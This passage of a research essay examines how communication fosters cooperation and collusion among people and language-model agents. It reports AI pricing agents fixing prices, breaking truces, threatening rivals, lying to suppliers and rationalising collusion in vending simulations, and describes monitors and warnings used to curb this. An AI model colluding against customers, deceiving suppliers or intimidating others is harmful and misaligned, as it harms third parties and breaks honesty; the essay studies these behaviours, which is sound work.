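| Meaningless text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

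The meaningless text, such as a remark that grass is green, steadied Falcon about as much as a real message did and gave Qwen more than half the benefit of one. So some of what looks like a response to communication is a response to extra text of any kind.

The content of the message still mattered. When the same meaningless remarks appeared to come from the partner, all four models became less steady, perhaps because a partner who talks about grass seems unreliable. When both messages appeared to come from the same speaker, a real message beat the meaningless one by 21 points in Qwen and by 5 to 10 points in the other three.

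Qwen also responded much more to words attributed to its partner than to words attributed to itself, regardless of who wrote them. If it had mainly been staying consistent with its own statements, it should have responded more to the words attributed to itself. But this didn't test promises, because the prompt forbade agents to reveal their plans and the replays measured steadiness rather than cooperation.

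The replays also leave most of the original effect unexplained. Messages had cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but in the replays its partner's latest message made no difference. The replayed rounds came from pairs that had been talking throughout, so the text already contained their earlier messages and a settled pattern of play.

In a second set of replays, the researchers changed both the partner's last action and its message, which was either friendly, stressing mutual benefit, or selfish, putting the partner's own score first. The selfish message made Gemma switch 12 points more than the friendly one did when the partner had just cooperated, but 24 points less when the partner had just defected. The other models' responses also depended on the partner's last action. The presence of extra text alone can't explain this, so the effect of a message seems to depend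 on its sender's behavior even in these small models.

Finally, Lorè and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma. They took the average difference in activity between reading the friendly message and reading the selfish one, then removed that component whenever an agent chose an action. Removing it at the 22nd of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random, since it was still confident about each choice. The effect on Falcon was similar and was strongest at the 20th layer.

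This is good evidence that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but weaker evidence that the component carries the meaning of the messages. The two messages point toward different actions, so the component might represent "choose A" rather than mutual benefit. The researchers also didn't remove a random component of the same kind for comparison. Larger models may not alternate even without talk, in which case talk would have no alternation to correct.

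### Tests that could tell the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism predicts that cooperation will change when an experimenter alters one thing and leaves the rest of the conversation as it was.

| Possible cause | Test | What the result would mean | Run on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling on a joint strategy | Change the payoffs or announce the last round, so that cooperation is no longer an equilibrium | If talk stops helping, agents were probably coordinating. If it still helps, they had another reason. | Partly. Zhu and colleagues announced the last round to agents that could gossip. |
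| Keeping a promise to someone | Switch the partner after the promise | More cooperation with the original partner suggests commitment. | Apparently not |
| Consistency with earlier text | Hide the model's own message from it, but leave the partner's reply | If cooperation falls, the model's own words mattered. If not, the reply or a general habit was enough. | Apparently not. Shi and colleagues did the reverse, adding announcements the models hadn't written. |
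| A social norm | Script what others did and, separately, what they approve of | A response to both fits a norm. A response to behaviour alone suggests copying. | Half of it. Chen scripted behaviour, without a conversation. |
| Group identity | Shuffle the group labels | If agents follow a new label at once, shared history isn't needed. | Yes, by Chen and by Del Giudice and colleagues |
| Steadier play | Replace the message with meaningless text | If it works as well, the content isn't needed. | Yes, by Lorè and colleagues, for switching but not for cooperation |

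Changing the payoffs has given mixed results so far. Anwar and Georgalos describe earlier work in which models cooperated a great deal but hardly responded to the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. People respond strongly to the chance of another round. A model that ignores these incentives when it can't send messages is unlikely to be using messages to pick the better of two equilibria.

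Other models do respond to how likely a game is to end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments with increasingly high chances of a match ending after each round. Google's Gemini grew harsher as the chance rose, and defected unconditionally once it reached 75%. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as it rose from 10% to 25%. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models also took account of a known ending. So talk may work through strategy in some models and through something else in others, in which case an average over both kinds would not describe either.

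Experiments on norms have yet to separate the effect of what others approve of from the effect of what they do. An experimenter could show an agent a group whose members give little but all say that people ought to give more. Chen comes close with a test of betrayal. After an agent's own group had betrayed it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or repayment did. A reprimand expresses disapproval, but it also suggests how the group will behave next, so the agent may have responded only to the behavior it expected.

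The largest gap is the lack of a test on models that switches partners after a promise, as Vanberg did with people. Such a test could also detect a model that cooperates only because it is continuing its earlier text. That model should cooperate as readily with a new partner, even one who has received no promise from anyone, as with the partner it made the promise to.

Vanberg's partner switch would be easier to run on models than on people. Vanberg could observe each dictator with only one recipient after any given conversation, whereas an experimenter can copy a model's conversation and continue it with each kind of partner. The same promise from the same model would then appear in every condition, which would rule out the possibility that the promisers were more cooperative to begin with. The experimenter would have to disguise the game, perhaps as a request between colleagues, because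 a model trained on descriptions of Vanberg's experiment might reproduce its result.

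## How talk helps people cooperate against outsiders

In most of the games so far, cooperation hurt nobody, but people also cooperate to fix prices or cheat an employer. Collusion is cooperation that benefits the parties at the expense of outsiders, who are affected by what the parties do but take no part in their conversation. Collusion is tacit when the parties reach it without exchanging messages.

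### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 a unit to make. Twelve buyers want one unit each and would pay up to $3.50 for it. Each seller charges either $2 or $2.50. The buyers all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. These are one seller's profits:

| | The other charges $2.50 | The other charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge $2.50** | $9 | $0 |
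| **You charge $2** | $12 | $6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. Each seller earns more by charging $2 whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both charge $2.50 than if both charge $2. If the same sellers meet repeatedly, they can sustain the high price with grim trigger as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%.

An agreement to charge $2.50 raises the sellers' total profit from $12 to $18. Each buyer pays 50 cents more, so the buyers lose the $6 that the sellers gain. The agreement can also cost the buyers more than the sellers gain. If two of the twelve buyers would pay no more than $2.25, they stop buying when the price goes up, so the sellers gain only $3 while the buyers lose $5.50.

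The sellers' table leaves out what happens to the buyers. A researcher who gave people only this table and measured how often they chose the high price would record a successful cartel as a rise in cooperation.

### When sellers can talk

Competition law in most countries forbids firms to talk about prices, but treats high prices differently if firms reach them without talking. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, point out that economic theory gives little support to this distinction, because firms can't enforce an illegal agreement in court and so have the same incentives to keep prices high whether or not they have talked.

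To find out how much difference talk makes, they had 168 students in Exeter run firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Production cost nothing, and 300 buyers, who existed only in the rules, would pay up to 100 each. Whichever firm charged least served them all, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared the profit. The same firms met for at least 20 rounds, with a 5/6 chance of each further round after that. They then played a second phase in which they could type to one another for a minute before each round. These are the average selling prices:

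| Number of firms | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when firms could talk. Without talking, pairs of firms kept prices fairly high, while larger groups competed them down almost to cost. Talk therefore made the most difference to groups of four, which could not collude silently but did so well once they could discuss it.

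Equilibrium selection explains part of this, but it doesn't easily explain the eight-firm markets. A firm that shares the market with *n* − 1 others gets 1/*n* of the profit each round, whereas a firm that undercuts gets nearly all of it once and then, if the others retaliate, nothing. Sharing pays only if the chance of another round is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. For eight firms that is 7/8, slightly more than the 5/6 chance in the experiment. By this calculation they had no high-price equilibrium to settle on, yet talk raised their average price from about 1 to 55. The effect weakened over time, and their average for the last five rounds was 39.

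Prices also stayed high after groups stopped talking. Groups of four that talked in the first phase but not in the second still had an average price of 67 in the second. Groups that never talked averaged 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second, so practice alone doesn't explain the high prices. A regulator who breaks up a cartel's meetings may therefore not see prices fall immediately, and a fine based on the size of the price drop would understate the harm.

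Players used the chat to repair agreements as well as to make them. When a firm offered customers a price one point below the agreed 100, the others often complained and then proposed going back to 100. In eight of 19 such cases, the price did not fall further in the next round. One player wrote to an undercutter, "YOU'VE BETRAYED MY TRUST COMPLETELY".

### What colluders need to say

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, quote a document from a 1985 European case against wood pulp producers. Finnish producers offered to respect a Spanish firm's dominance in Spain if it raised its prices elsewhere, but said they would reconsider if they heard of prices below $360. The message combines a promise with a threat, and Cooper and Kühn wanted to know which of the two helps firms collude.

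In one experiment, 346 American students played pairs of linked games, with a new partner for each pair. In the first game, each player chose a low, medium or high price. If both chose high, each got 60 points, but a player who chose medium while the other chose high got 114. In the second game, each player got 120 points if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low. All three outcomes were equilibria, so players could use the second game to punish cheating in the first.

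A player who undercut the other gained 54 points. The cheater then lost 30 points if the pair moved from high to medium in the second game, or 90 if they moved to low. Since cheating still paid off after a move to medium, only a threat to choose low could make the agreement worth keeping.

After ten rounds without talk, 4% of players chose the high price in the first game. Some of them could then choose messages from a menu, which let them say what both players should do if either broke the agreement. Players in Camera and colleagues' experiment couldn't send this kind of conditional message, but being able to send it didn't help much here. High prices became more common for a few rounds and then largely disappeared. When players chose a threat, 90% of the time it was to charge the medium price, which was too weak a punishment.

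In free chat, players who made explicit threats always threatened to charge the low price. Collusion dipped for several rounds but recovered as threats became more common, and 72% of players chose the high price in the last round. Controlling for the other things people wrote, receiving an explicit threat made a player 26 percentage points less likely to cheat on an agreement. Players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely to cheat, though perhaps trustworthy people are more inclined to make such promises. Hearing a promise had no clear effect on whether the listener cheated.

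In another version, players could talk again between the two games, and collusion was higher and steadier than in any of the others. In theory, talking again should have ended collusion, because players might agree to forgive a cheater. After one player had cheated, somebody did propose high prices in 89% of conversations, and punishments were milder.

Cooper and Kühn think people were afraid of being scolded, since 73% of those whose partners cheated told the partner off. The evidence for this fear is indirect. The 20 people who were scolded broke about half their agreements and cheated no less afterwards. The other 56 hardly ever cheated, but that is partly why nobody scolded them.

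Newer experiments also find that a definite plan matters. Maximilian Andres and colleagues at the University of Potsdam report that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about what the cartel would do. Expressly distancing oneself from the communication cancelled this effect. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* found that firms facing sanctions talked less explicitly about fixing prices, and that less explicit talk went with lower average prices. A ban on price talk may therefore lower prices partly by making conversations vaguer, even when it doesn't stop them.

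These experiments don't measure how willing people are to hurt buyers. Fonseca and Normann's buyers were not real, and Cooper and Kühn's instructions labeled the choices with letters and never mentioned prices, so the students had little reason to see their cooperation as different from any other kind.

### Lying together

Research on dishonesty comes closer, because the experimenters lose money when players lie. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number too. If the two reports matched, each player got that many euros, and otherwise neither got anything. The players' interests didn't conflict, so this is not a social dilemma, and only their own honesty kept them from lying.

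The 20 pairs in the experiment reported a match 82% of the time, whereas honest pairs would report one about 17% of the time. People who played both parts alone reported one 55% of the time. When player B got €1 whatever happened, and so had nothing to gain by lying, pairs still reported a match in about 42% of rounds.

These pairs could not chat, but the number A reported could serve as an invitation. Five of the As reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five Bs reported a match every time.

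In *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption*, Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues (2023) added a chat to the game. An honest pair would expect 1.7 matches over ten rounds. Silent pairs reported 4.5, and pairs that could chat reported 6.1. In a second experiment with 766 people, some pairs could chat only about everyday topics the researchers gave them. Silent pairs reported 3.4 matches, pairs restricted to everyday topics reported 4.4, and pairs that could discuss anything reported 5.2.

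Small talk thus produced more than half of the effect of free conversation, even though people who can't mention the task can't agree or promise to lie. Talk about an unrelated subject had no effect on cooperation in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues and only a modest one in Namibia. Small talk may have had a larger effect in the dice game because the two players wanted the same thing. They had no reason to distrust each other, so a little friendliness may have been enough.

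Tønnesen and colleagues also asked people how much they felt they were collaborating. Tønnesen thinks conversation makes people feel connected and so more inclined to cheat together, according to Aarhus University's *Communication encourages groups to cheat*. But in the statistical analysis, the feeling of collaborating accounted for only about 0.1 of the one extra match that small talk produced, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

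### Who each mechanism takes into account

Outsiders' payoffs play no part in settling on a joint strategy. The sellers' 50% threshold depends only on what they earn by keeping to the agreement, by undercutting and by competing, so it would be the same if the buyers' $6 were $600. The threats Cooper and Kühn studied worked in the same way, by changing what the two players expected to earn.

A promise commits the speaker only to the person who receives it. Dictators in Vanberg's experiment were more generous to the person they had promised than to a stranger who had a promise from somebody else. By the same reasoning, sellers who promise each other to charge $2.50 owe the buyers nothing, and each may feel that it would be wrong to charge them less. A promise can protect outsiders too if somebody makes it to them. In Rome, for example, mutual promises almost closed the gap between red and blue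 players.

Group identity makes people give more weight to insiders' interests, which is different from being kinder to everyone. Suppose your fellow seller charges $2.50. If you undercut, you gain $3, the other seller loses $9 and the buyers save $6. If you value the other seller's dollars at more than a third of your own and ignore the buyers, you will keep to the agreement. But if you value everyone else's dollars at half of your own, undercutting is worth 3 − 4.5 + 3, or $1.50, to you. It remains worthwhile at any equal weight below one. To sustain this cartel, the sellers have to care more about each other than about their customers.

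Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes found that discussion doubled giving within a room but barely increased giving to people in the next room. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* (2025) likewise cites evidence that people deceive more for their group than for themselves alone. The effect of small talk on cheating also fits an explanation based on shared identity, because small talk leaves little room for plans or promises. But a shared identity should have made the players feel more like partners, and the measured feeling of collaboration explained little of the effect.

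Norms could help or harm outsiders, depending on which one the conversation brings to mind. A norm of honesty protects the people a lie would harm, but a norm of loyalty can keep the liars from betraying each other. *Encouraging cooperation* reports that people who had worked on a task together also cooperated more with members of another group. In the cartel chats, by contrast, players called undercutting unfair, applying a familiar idea of fairness only to the firms.

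Talk can also weaken a norm that outsiders depend on. In *What Do You Recommend?*, Krasteva (2025) describes a study of teams that report their own budgets and argues that members who talk revise their beliefs about what the others do and expect, the two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition. Honest members are more likely than dishonest ones to adjust, so the team may become less honest. Committed rule followers offer some protection against this. Gross and De Dreu (2021), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, found that groups that included them cheated less.

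### Making the harm visible

If norms can protect outsiders, people should act differently when they know that somebody will be hurt. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions in which 10,923 people could lie to earn money for their group. Groups lied less when the money came from a third party, such as another participant or a charity, than when it came from the research budget.

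The pooled result compares experiments that differ in many other ways, but Leib and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Castillo and colleagues in which groups lied less when their lies would harm a charity. Leib has since suggested that organisations could reduce group dishonesty by drawing more attention to its harm.

This may work less well for price fixing, because the harm is spread over many people. Bicchieri's formula counts only the largest loss that a breach causes to any one person. If we extend it to the buyers, undercutting the other seller is a breach of loyalty that costs that seller $9, while overcharging is a breach of fairness that costs each buyer 50 cents. A seller who cared equally about both norms would mind undercutting 18 times as much as overcharging, even though the buyers lose $6 in total. If people judge harm this way, telling sellers how much one customer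 loses will hardly move them, and telling them the total may not either.

### Bringing the outsider into the conversation

The other remedy is to let the outsider talk as well. The closest test is *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012), in which two groups competed by spending costly effort. Each group's strength was set by its least active member, so members who couldn't talk had trouble coordinating on a high effort. When members could talk within their own group, they coordinated better and competed harder. Payoffs fell, because if both groups double their effort, each is as likely to win as before but has spent more. When the two groups could talk to each other, competition became less destructive and payoffs rose.

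Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang let only one of the two groups talk in a follow-up study, *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015). Competition was more aggressive and less efficient than when neither group could talk, though the harm was smaller than when both could. Groups still voted to let themselves talk.

Including more people in the conversation doesn't always help. Two rival sellers who agree to fix a price avoid a costly contest, but whether that is good depends on who was benefiting from the contest. *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* studied teams competing for a prize. Talk within teams increased effort, as in Cason and colleagues' contest, but the researchers expected talk between teams to lead to collusion and reduce effort. That would be a loss for an employer who set up the tournament to get more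 work done.

Neither market experiment put a real buyer in the sellers' chat, but we can work out what a buyer might achieve there. If all twelve buyers would pay $3.50, the higher price costs them exactly what the sellers gain. The buyers couldn't pay the sellers enough to lower the price and still come out ahead, so they would have to appeal to fairness or ask for a promise.

If two of the buyers would stop buying when the price rose from $2 to $2.50, the buyers would lose $5.50 and the sellers would gain only $3. The buyers could then pay the sellers $4 to keep the price at $2, and both sides would be better off. But each buyer would prefer the others to pay, so the buyers would have to solve their own social dilemma before they could bargain with the sellers.

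## Collusion among language models that can talk

Sellers run by language models can keep prices high without communicating. Talking may therefore contribute little to a cartel among models that can talk. To judge what messages add, we need to know how such sellers behave without them.

### High prices without messages

The standard experiment, described in Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), is by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Two copies of GPT-4 ran competing firms for 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for itself, but could not write to the other. A unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium if the firms set prices only once, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the two firms' total profit, was 1.93.

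Fish and colleagues told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. In one version of the prompt, they also told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. The researchers also rewound some finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with ones that expressed worry about starting a price war. The agent then charged more, so what a model writes to itself can raise its prices even when no one else reads it.

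Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the second prompt, 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive price.

The effect also depends on who the sellers are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with DeepSeek-R1, again without messages. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and "short-sighted" ones over a short period:

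| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simple trial-and-error algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
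| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Apart from the jump with three sellers, these results resemble those from the silent markets in Fonseca and Normann's experiment with students. If models also behave like the students when they can talk, messages should raise prices most in markets with four or more sellers, because prices there have the most room to rise above their level in silent markets.

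### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

In theory, tacit collusion lasts because each seller expects the others to punish a price cut. But agents may also set high prices because they are bad at pricing, so a high price doesn't prove that they would punish a cut.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single period, and compared the other seller's next prices in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also drops to 1.63. Even without collusion, a seller maximizing its immediate profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut. Punishment is a stronger response that makes the cut unprofitable.

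Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested as pricing agents without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Other models often charged high prices for a reason unrelated to their rivals. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, as if the market had switched currencies, six of the seven agents they checked changed their prices relative to the competitive price. A seller working out the best price, with or without a cartel, would have multiplied its own price by ten as well.

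The agents' statements did not reliably predict their behavior. Open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. The model learned to keep its price high when trained against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. Pairs of copies from either kind of training could charge the same high price and earn the same profit. But copies trained against the price-copying rival didn't respond to a price cut, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched it, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. So a model that learned only how to respond to undercutting could end up enforcing high prices with a copy of itself.

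Agents that could send messages still did not threaten each other, at least in a small model. In a separate trading game, Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents send one message per period. The agents proposed acting together in about 80% of cases, but none made threats or responded when another agent started trading more aggressively.

### Five sellers and five buyers

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared sellers that could send messages with sellers that couldn't. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade at most one lot per round. Sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and the software matched the lowest asking prices with the highest bids. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their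 two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

In ten sessions, each seller could message the others every round, while in another ten, sellers could not communicate. Sellers that could talk kept their asking prices above $90 on average, and the prices grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. A model that scored the sellers' private reasoning, without seeing their messages, also found more signs of coordination when the sellers could talk.

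The higher asking prices did not increase the sellers' profits. The table includes three further versions, described below, in which sellers could also talk. The last column gives a rough estimate of the number of trades, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade. A session could have at most 150 trades.

| Version | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Implied number of trades |
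|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could talk earned more on each trade but made far fewer trades. Every trade creates $20 of value for the two sides to share, so making about 36 fewer trades eliminated more than $700 of value. Buyers lost an estimated $570 or so, and sellers around $160. Unlike the cartel in the earlier two-seller example, which enriched its members, this one seems to have hurt sellers as well as buyers.

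All of these figures are shaky. The 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap for both prices and profits. In another of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 sellers with the same message channel earned $603 when some of the buyers were a different model, a difference almost as large as the one between talking and silence. The paper also treats $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 could balance supply and demand. The best evidence that talking had an effect is therefore that asking prices rose and converged, which doesn't prove that the sellers formed a working cartel.

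The choice of model made a modest difference. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, because Claude lowered its price more readily to secure a sale. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37 and earned the highest total profit of the three groups, $638. The intervals for these groups overlap too.

Pressure for profit had a much clearer effect. A note supposedly from the chief executive told sellers that management tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were unhealthy. The average trade price rose by almost $6, and total profit fell. Because the note rewarded high prices rather than the number of trades, each seller could satisfy it alone by refusing to lower its prices. Agrawal and colleagues also consider this possibility.

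In the version with oversight, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and another model read their messages. Once it found clear collusion, the software limited all sellers to messages of five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, slightly below the price without messages. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the warning and how much from the message limit. The drop disappeared when sellers also received the chief executive's note.

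### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Some of the newest models have made price agreements in a less scripted setting. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending machines for a year. In the arena version, several models have machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* says that a model's score is its final bank balance. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the instruction begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A summary page titled *Andon Labs* adds that the prompt used to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

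Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in February 2026. *Claude formed a price cartel* reports that it proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Its rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was coordinating with GPT-5.2's agent. Accounts differ on how many rivals joined. *Claude formed a price cartel* describes an attempt to recruit all three, while TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions an agreement with one rival on the price of water.

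Later Claude models also fixed prices, though Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did so less often than its predecessors. In one case, it wondered whether other agents could report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another, it turned down a similar deal as risky and probably against the rules.

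Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start any price collusion in five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of them concerned coordination, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference in collusion.

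In the July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Customers in the arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so if three sellers share the market equally, one that undercuts the others by a cent reduces its margin from 65 cents to 64 and nearly triples its sales until they react.

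According to Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Opus 5 sold no water the following day and wrote to Sol, accusing it of manipulation. It said it would not report Sol to management, because Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. But when Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management never intervened in any dispute.

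Sol's price cut was atypical, since Opus 5 was responsible for most of the broken agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 truces that Opus 5 broke across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 still proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games.

By September, the behaviour had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. It still lied to suppliers about the prices it had paid elsewhere, so its refusal to collude did not reflect general honesty.

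### What held the agreements together

Most of the emails that Andon Labs and the press quote are attempts to agree on a joint strategy by naming a price and explaining why everyone would gain from it. When Opus 4.6 told one rival that another had already agreed, it also gave that rival a reason to expect that it wouldn't be alone in charging the higher price.

Opus 4.8 went further and combined a promise with a threat, much like the Finnish wood pulp producers in the 1985 case. It warned a rival that it and a third seller had larger reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war, then offered to hold its own price if the rival returned to the agreed one. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 made such threats frequently, unlike the small models in Tran and Yu's trading game. A forced price cut in a copy of the arena could settle whether it would have carried them out. Opus 5 responded more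 mildly to Sol. It matched Sol's price of $2.14, which ended Sol's advantage but left both of them only a cent below the agreed floor.

Promises played a smaller part. The agents made them easily and often broke them, as one would expect from Shi and colleagues' experiments on announcements. Sol's complaint about Opus 5 could suggest that Sol saw the agreement as an obligation, but Sol had already broken it, and getting a competitor disqualified would have helped Sol's business.

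When the agents mentioned norms, they mostly cited them as reasons against the cartel. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks such rationalisations often came from the model's awareness that its customers weren't real. If so, the simulation may overstate how readily the model would overcharge real people, though nobody can rely on a model to always distinguish real customers from simulated ones.

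The agents showed little sign of group feeling. In the July test they knew their competitors were also AI models, though not which ones, but none of them appealed to this in the quoted emails. The closest thing to solidarity is Opus 4.8's phrase "Jordan and I", which it used to intimidate the third seller.

This reading rests on excerpts that Andon Labs and reporters chose because they were striking. The company's published comparisons are between models, not between arenas with and without email, so they can't show how much the emails raised prices. An email also doesn't prove what caused the next price, since an agent that announced a price of $2.50 might have charged it anyway.

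### If models kept their promises to each other

Customers benefit when the members of a cartel break their promises to each other. Each time Sol or Opus 5 undercut an agreed price, a customer paid less for a drink. Sellers that expect betrayal also have less reason to agree on prices in the first place. Training models to keep their word to other agents would make them better partners in honest work, but could also make their cartels more stable.

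In the earlier example of two sellers, a seller who undercuts a rival charging $2.50 gains $3 and saves the buyers $6. Suppose the sellers have promised each other to charge $2.50, and that each dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing $4. The cartel then holds even if they meet just once and nobody can retaliate.

Suppose a seller also cares about the buyers but gives no weight to the other seller's profit. If it values the buyers' dollars at more than a sixth of its own, their $6 saving is worth more than $1 to it, and it will break the promise. But a strong enough aversion to breaking promises can outweigh this concern for the buyers. If the seller dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing $10, it will keep to the agreement even if it values the buyers' dollars as highly as its own, because undercutting is then worth only $9 to it (its own $3 gain plus the buyers' $6 saving).

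A seller should consider how an agreement would affect outsiders before promising to keep it. Compared with competing at $2, the agreement earns each seller an extra $3 and costs the buyers $6. A seller that valued the buyers' dollars more than half as much as its own would refuse the agreement, even if it faithfully kept the promises it did make. Developers could also teach models that an agreement to harm third parties creates no obligation, which is similar to how courts treat cartel contracts.

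Nobody seems to have tested whether training models to keep promises strengthens their cartels. Tran and Yu's small model suggests that it is reasonable to worry about this, because it learned to match price cuts for an unrelated purpose and then enforced high prices with copies of itself. Opus 5.5, however, refused to collude but was still willing to deceive suppliers. This suggests that developers can change how a model treats cartels without first changing how honest it is, so they might then be able to make it more reliable without making it better at colluding.

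### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents that someone is watching. Garra tried this and two stronger measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy. These are the average prices near the end:

| Remedy | Prompt against undermining profit | Prompt that mentions undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
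| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

With the first prompt, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly higher with the warning than without it, although seven runs are too few to conclude much from this difference.

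The penalty worked better. The software reduced each seller's profit by an amount that grew as its prices rose further above the competitive level and stayed there longer. The agents did not know the rule and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. A real regulator would find this harder to copy, because the formula requires knowing the competitive price.

Adding the third seller had the largest effect, even though it set random prices centred on the old competitive price and didn't try to undercut the others. Some of the fall in prices is ordinary competition, which the lower benchmark of 1.38 allows for. But the two language models ended up charging less than that benchmark, so they may have been misjudging the new market as well as colluding less.

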